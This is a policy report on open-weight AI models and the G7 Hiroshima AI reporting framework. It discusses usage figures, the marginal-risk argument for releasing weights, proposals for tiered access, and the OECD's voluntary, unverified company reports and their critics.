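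The most recent figures, also from OpenRouter, appear in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. The other 77% includes closed models from smaller companies, so it is an upper limit on the open-weight share. It is also probably far above the share in the wider economy, because OpenRouter's data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy straight from a developer. Although their share fell, the four companies' closed models handled nearly forty times as many tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026 as in January 2025.

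Researchers also use open-weight models heavily. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, a 2026 study of research papers, found that 44% of that year's papers relying on a single model family used an open-weight one. Chinese models made up about 60% of this open-weight use. The OECD ranks the United States first in developing open-weight models, which is true by the number on sale in its database. But China overtook the United States in downloads in late July 2025, a few weeks before the primer came out. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and US models had 723 million, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026).

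Open-weight models are still slightly behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026, on an index that combines many tests. In cyber capabilities the lag was six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. A government that notices a dangerous ability in a closed model therefore has between a few months and a year before people can download something similar.

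### What changes when the weights are public

The OECD lists eleven benefits and six broad risks "in no particular order". Most of them arise because people who have the weights no longer depend on the developer.

This independence is mostly good for users. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to a supplier, and a model on a phone works without an internet connection. Start-ups can adapt an existing model to a neglected language for far less than it would cost to train a new one. Researchers can look inside the model, which an API seldom allows, and check whether it performs as well as its developer says. More people can also influence how AI behaves. All of this takes computers, data and skilled staff, so the benefits go first to organisations that already have them.

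The OECD also credits open-weight models with helping researchers trace harmful behaviour to its causes, partly through the training data, but its definition of these models doesn't require developers to publish that data. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is more careful, and points out that studying how a model picks up bias requires the data as well as the weights.

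The risks come from the developer's loss of control. Users can remove a model's safeguards, the developer can't see what they do with it, and nobody can make them install a fix. A release is also permanent, because hosting sites can delete their own copies but not those that people already have. Deletion is still a real obstacle for casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The best-documented harm is sexual imagery. The OECD cites research linking the release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion to a significant rise in child abuse material and in fake sexual images of real people.

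Published weights may also contain other people's text. Models memorise some of their training material, and researchers have extracted passages of copyrighted books from open-weight models. Attackers can also extract personal data, or use the weights to work out whether a particular record was in the training set. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers and block users who try this, but neither is possible once the weights are published. Judges in Munich and London have taken different views of what a model contains. If a court found that published weights contained unlawful copies, the developer could not recall the weights.

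### The marginal-risk argument

To weigh these benefits and risks, the OECD recommends looking at marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model's weights adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. It takes the idea from Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 that included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, both of which have an interest in open models. Put as a series of premises, the argument is roughly this:

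1. A decision about release can only affect the harm that the release would cause.
2. Some people already commit fraud, write malware and fake sexual images with other tools, and would continue if the weights stayed private.
3. Existing defences, such as spam filters, stop some of the additional attempts, and defenders can build new ones.
4. The harm left over is the most that withholding the weights could prevent.
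5. Withholding them is therefore justified only if this remaining harm is greater than the benefits of release.

The fifth premise goes further than Kapoor and colleagues, who state that their framework has no way to weigh risks against benefits. The framework also doesn't cover risks that nobody has thought of. It has six steps: identify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of additional risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to fake sexual images and found considerable marginal risk, because open models let people with no expertise make pictures of a specific person, sometimes on a phone. They found little marginal risk when they applied it to automated searches for software flaws.

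They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. This is a fair criticism of the studies, but a lack of evidence of additional risk does not show that the risk is small. This matters more for open weights than for most products, because a company cannot recall weights that others have downloaded as it could recall a faulty car.

The conclusion about software flaws now looks outdated. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to exploit such flaws, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A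 supporter of open release could reply that closed models had reached a similar level of cyber skill six or seven months earlier. That is a sound argument about marginal risk, but the developer of a closed model can watch for such attacks and cut off the customer, so open release still adds some risk.

The OECD called the biological and chemical weapons risk from AI speculative and the evidence inconclusive. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies that found chatbots gave would-be attackers little more information than the internet did. Özcan and colleagues compare two later reports. The US National Academies found that specialised biological design tools could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own, while the research organisation RAND warned that general-purpose models were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both agreed that making a weapon still took substantial expertise.

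Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk that Claude Opus 4, a closed model from 2025, could help with such weapons. If open models trail closed ones by four months in general and by less than a year on most measures, as the 2026 figures indicate, similar abilities should now be available for download. That makes the risk harder to dismiss as speculative, but it doesn't show that a novice could turn a chatbot's advice into a working weapon.

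### The boiling frog

The OECD raises its own objection to marginal risk, which it calls the "boiling frog" effect. Assessors compare each new model with what is already available, and every release makes that baseline a little more permissive.

In an invented example, the risk of some harm starts at 100. Each release raises the risk by 5% from its level after the previous release, and the assessors consider a 5% increase acceptable. The risk is 105 after the first release, 110.25 after the second and about 163 after the tenth. After fifteen releases it has more than doubled. Every decision was correct by the assessors' rule because they judged each release only against the one before, so nobody ever had to approve the 63% increase over the first ten releases.

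A fixed baseline would prevent this. If assessors allowed no more than 20% above the original level, they would reject the fourth release, which would take the risk to about 122. But rejecting it would achieve very little if a competitor is going to publish a similar model anyway, and marginal analysis is the right way to find that out. Better defences could also offset the increases. If they reduced the risk by 5% between releases, the total would hardly change. Assessors need to know both the increase, to judge whether rejecting a release would help, and the total, to judge whether the risk is tolerable.

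The OECD proposes "a more holistic and adaptive risk framework" but never describes one. It does suggest some questions the framework would cover: whether the same benefits are available without publishing the weights, whether something other than secrecy would reduce the risk, and what society loses if the model stays closed. A working framework would also need a limit on total risk, a fixed date to measure from, someone to do the measuring, and a rule for models that fail, because without these a developer can call almost any internal review holistic.

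Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, come closer to a procedure. Their report is dated July 2025, just before the primer appeared, and they posted it as a preprint in February 2026. They propose basing the degree of access to a model on its demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as researchers apply for medical data from the UK Biobank. Other researchers could work with a model in a closed environment without obtaining the weights. Models unsafe to release at any level would stay private. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests.

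This answers the question of what happens to a model that fails, which the primer leaves open. But the thresholds are still missing, and the middle tier looks fragile. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's restricted release of its first LLaMA model in 2023 as an example of how hard such restrictions are to enforce. One careless researcher can make a restricted download public, so the closed environment seems safer. The scheme would also need the support of the Chinese companies that now publish many of the most popular open models, and they have no obvious reason to join.

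### The paper for the G7

The OECD returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Benefits of AI openness*, a discussion paper that France had requested for its G7 presidency. The paper covers an "AI stack" that includes data, tools and computing power as well as models. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the OECD found that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones at launch, often at a much lower price. A Ukrainian summary, UkrINTEI's *ОЕСР*, adds that open models save money only at scale, while closed models in the cloud remain cheaper for small workloads.

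The OECD also found a statistically significant link between economic growth in 33 countries and open-source AI activity, measured by contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The link is weak evidence about open weights, because a country with a growing technology industry would probably have more programmers on GitHub whether or not openness caused the growth.

The OECD paper does not cover risks and leaves them to future research. G7 ministers then cited it for the economic benefits of openness and wrote that "future work would be needed" on malicious use, security and accountability, although the OECD had published a primer on those risks nine months earlier.

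## The Hiroshima reporting framework for AI developers

The OECD wrote its papers on foresight, scraping and openness mainly for governments, but its reporting framework is aimed at companies. Organisations that build or use advanced AI fill in a questionnaire about how they manage its risks. The OECD publishes their answers in full on a public website and doesn't check whether they are true.

### From Hiroshima to Paris

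G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in that city in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. By December the G7 had adopted guiding principles for everyone who works with AI and a voluntary Code of Conduct for developers of advanced systems.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sets out the Code's 11 actions in its guide for reporting organisations, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). Developers should find and reduce risks before they release a system, and deal with vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards. They should publish what the system can and can't do, share information about incidents, disclose their risk policies, and guard against hackers and dishonest staff. They should also label AI-generated content where this is technically feasible, invest in safety research, support international technical standards, and protect personal data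 and intellectual property. Finally, they should prioritise AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education. None of the 11 actions sets a level of risk at which a developer should hold a system back, so two companies can both follow the Code while setting very different thresholds.

At first nobody had a way to tell who was following the Code. The G7 committed to monitoring compliance in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, then asked the OECD to work out how. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries. The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and specialist AI compliance and auditing firms, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD then set out to remove overlaps with other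 reporting schemes and build a simpler online form.

The OECD and the French government launched the reporting framework in Paris on 7 February 2025, before the main sessions of the AI Action Summit there on 10 and 11 February.

### How reporting works

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. This excludes organisations from up to 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. The word "advanced" excludes hardly anyone, because the OECD defines advanced AI systems in much the same way as AI systems in general. The first organisations to report included Google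 and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

The original form had 39 questions in seven sections. They covered identifying risks, managing risks and information security, public documentation, internal governance and incidents, the labelling of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. Most questions required a written answer, with no limit on length. The process, as described in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, has four steps:

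1. The organisation answers every question and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
2. OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has left nothing blank and that its links work. They may ask for supporting information that they won't publish.
3. The OECD publishes the whole report under the organisation's name and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand". The listing is neither an endorsement of its practices nor a certificate that it complies with the Code.
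4. The organisation submits a new report within 12 months.

The OECD may delist an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted contrary to what it reported. But it doesn't assess the substance of reports, so somebody else would have to discover the inaccuracy or the contrary conduct.

The yearly deadline is much easier to police. By 30 November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that had reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without filing again. Their old reports were still on the OECD's public list.

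### The first round

Thirteen companies pledged to report when the framework launched, according to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*, and the first reports were due by 15 April 2025. The first batch came from 19 organisations, made up of 12 of the 13 companies and seven others. Amazon, the thirteenth company, reported at the end of October.

The OECD and others have since given different totals, mostly because they counted at different times. The 19 reports came out in April, and one from the Canadian company TELUS Digital brought the total to 20 in May. Four more in October and November made 24, and one from the Indian company Infosys made 25 at the end of December. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives 25 as the number of reports analysed in its 2025 study. That must be a mistake, because the study came out in September and covered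 20.

Of the first 24 organisations, nine were Japanese and seven American. France, Italy and the UK, three of the seven countries that had commissioned the framework, had none.

### The OECD's analysis

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, the September study by Perset and Fialho Esposito, compared the 20 reports across the form's seven themes. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises ten findings. Larger technology companies tended to look at risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers published documentation about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts, which the public seldom sees. Most organisations told users when AI was involved,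 but few apart from some large companies used watermarks or similar technical labels.

The OECD calls these insights preliminary and acknowledges that the variety of participants sometimes made their reports hard to compare. A more serious limitation is that all the evidence comes from the companies' own descriptions, many of which the summary presents as facts about what organisations do. The summary also states that "investment in AI safety is growing", but a single round of reports can't show growth unless the companies supplied figures for earlier years.

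Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noticed that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the practices in these voluntary reports may therefore exist because of binding law.

### Two answers to one question

The form's first question is how an organisation defines and classifies the risks of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered it in April 2025.

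OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a detailed answer based on the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. Under this policy, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated "High" or further develops one rated "Critical". OpenAI also classifies risks as acceptable, in need of mitigation or unacceptable, based on their likelihood and impact. The answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a single sentence that refers readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website.

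In its answer, OpenAI describes two thresholds and what each one triggers. It doesn't explain how capable a "High" model is, who decides the rating, what makes a safeguard sufficient, or whether it has ever held a model back. Some of this may be in the Preparedness Framework, but the reader has to look for it there.

Anthropic's answer only refers readers to another page. That page could be more informative than OpenAI's whole report, but Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, so anyone who wants to know in 2027 what Anthropic was reporting in April 2025 would need an archived copy.

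A short report doesn't mean that a company manages risk badly. Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail on the form, even though they could give more, because they prefer to steer readers to documents they control.

Answers to other questions were sometimes more detailed and sometimes less. OpenAI reported that over 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before launch. That claim is concrete, but it measures the effort put into testing, not what the testers found. Both companies answered only "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to identify risks.

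### What the companies gained

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations, seven of them Japanese and four American. Most interviewees had written their company's report. Many valued preparing it because departments had to coordinate and agree on who was responsible for what. Some companies mainly rearranged material already public, while others had to collect new information. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments involved.

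The companies also wrote for different readers. Some wanted to show the G7 and the OECD that they followed international norms, and others hoped to influence regulators at home. Companies that sell to businesses wanted to help customers assess them as suppliers. Others wrote for the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs.

These benefits are plausible, but Ema and colleagues interviewed only companies that had chosen to report, and the other eight organisations, including Anthropic, did not give interviews. The sample therefore excluded any company that had looked at the form and decided it was a waste of time.

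The business lobby's hopes for the framework were mostly about regulation. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), issued the day before the first deadline, welcomed a common format that could make companies' safeguards comparable and supported efforts to make national rules more consistent. Amanda Craig, a senior policy director at Microsoft, said in an OECD press release (2025) that the framework could streamline reporting. Multinationals would rather file one report than many. But the OECD now warns on its website that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", so for now the report is additional to whatever else companies have to file.

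### Criticism and replies

Bogen and colleagues, working with two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, drew on a wider range of sources. They read the first 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or studied the framework. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn and mailing lists, so the survey is not representative. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports and are donors to Brookings, but the review is still critical.

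Reporting is voluntary, so a company with poor practices can choose not to report. The task force that helped to design the framework had 17 members, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, and Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half had reported. Meta and Mistral AI were both members, but neither had a report on the OECD's list by the end of November 2026, and nor did xAI or any Chinese developer. The framework therefore provides little information about the precautions taken by Meta, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers. Those precautions matter a great deal because these companies are known for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

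Supporters reply that a stricter scheme would attract even fewer companies. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* recounts that some participants told Ema and colleagues that publishing even a modest report deserves credit. This is a good defence of an undemanding form for a small start-up, but it doesn't explain why Meta, which can easily afford the work and helped to shape the questions, has not answered them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, is harsher about voluntary pledges in general. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) concludes that without a minimum standard in law, a few motivated companies adopt stronger controls while others neglect basic safeguards.

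Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could favour suppliers with good reports. Those buyers could then act as gatekeepers, as the bullion exchanges do in the gold trade.

**Unverified answers.** Most organisations did not clearly separate safeguards already in use from ones they were planning or testing. They described their tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. This was partly because many questions on the form covered only whether an organisation did something, not how or how well. For example, a company could describe its privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of its training data.

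The usual reply is that the OECD designed the framework to document practices and that others should check them. Ema and colleagues think outside audits might work better through a separate mechanism. This is reasonable, since the OECD would need a large technical staff and access to confidential systems to audit OpenAI or Google. Published answers also give journalists, customers and former employees something to contradict, but only if the answers are specific, and most were not. As an easier improvement, Bogen and colleagues propose that companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found.

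**The reports vary too much to compare.** The OECD wanted the reports to be comparable. Of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues read, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as users of other companies' AI. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. A customer choosing between two suppliers could easily end up comparing one company's general policy with another's tests of a single product.

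Participants told Ema and colleagues that this looseness had allowed companies working with small language models or adapting open-weight ones to take part. They were much more worried about how readers might use the results. When the researchers showed a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants strongly objected. They argued that rankings could penalise companies for honesty and discourage them from taking part, an argument the OECD repeats in its summary.

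Ranking the reports could place a company that admits to a weakness below one that hides it, especially if nobody verifies the answers. But customers and regulators who compare the reports will form their own rankings even if nobody publishes one. Bogen and colleagues note that some companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the form on 28 May 2026, at an event alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. It kept the seven sections but changed some questions and replaced the mostly written answers with a mix of multiple-choice and written ones. The OECD intended it to be easier for small and medium-sized firms, and for organisations that use AI without developing large models.

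According to Japan's ministry, 57 organisations had said by the launch that they would take part. The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November, so at least 22 of the 57 still had no report listed at the end of that month. Of the 35 reports, 16 came from organisations that had also reported in 2025, counting an unnamed entry that is probably Google's. The other 19 came from new participants, ten of them French. The French newcomers included RATP, which runs the Paris metro, but not Mistral, France's best-known AI developer. The most prominent new model developer was Cohere, from Canada.

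The new version has achieved the numbers the OECD wanted. Multiple-choice answers should also let readers count how many organisations have a particular safeguard, which was nearly impossible with the old reports. But a ticked box gives even less detail than a vague paragraph. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a mix of structured and open questions, and suggested a separate, lighter form for organisations that struggled with the main one, so that the OECD could keep its expectations of everyone else. The OECD adopted the mix but simplified the main form. It still does not verify what organisations report.

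The OECD's next analysis will use reports received by 1 September 2026. It will be the first with two rounds to compare, though the change of form will make it harder to tell whether companies have changed their practices or only their answers.

### Laws and outside audits

Binding laws go further for the largest developers. The EU's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Both laws set fines for developers that don't comply. Outside audits could address verification, the other gap in the OECD's framework. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. That agreement is also voluntary,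 but it includes Meta, which has not yet filled in the OECD's form.
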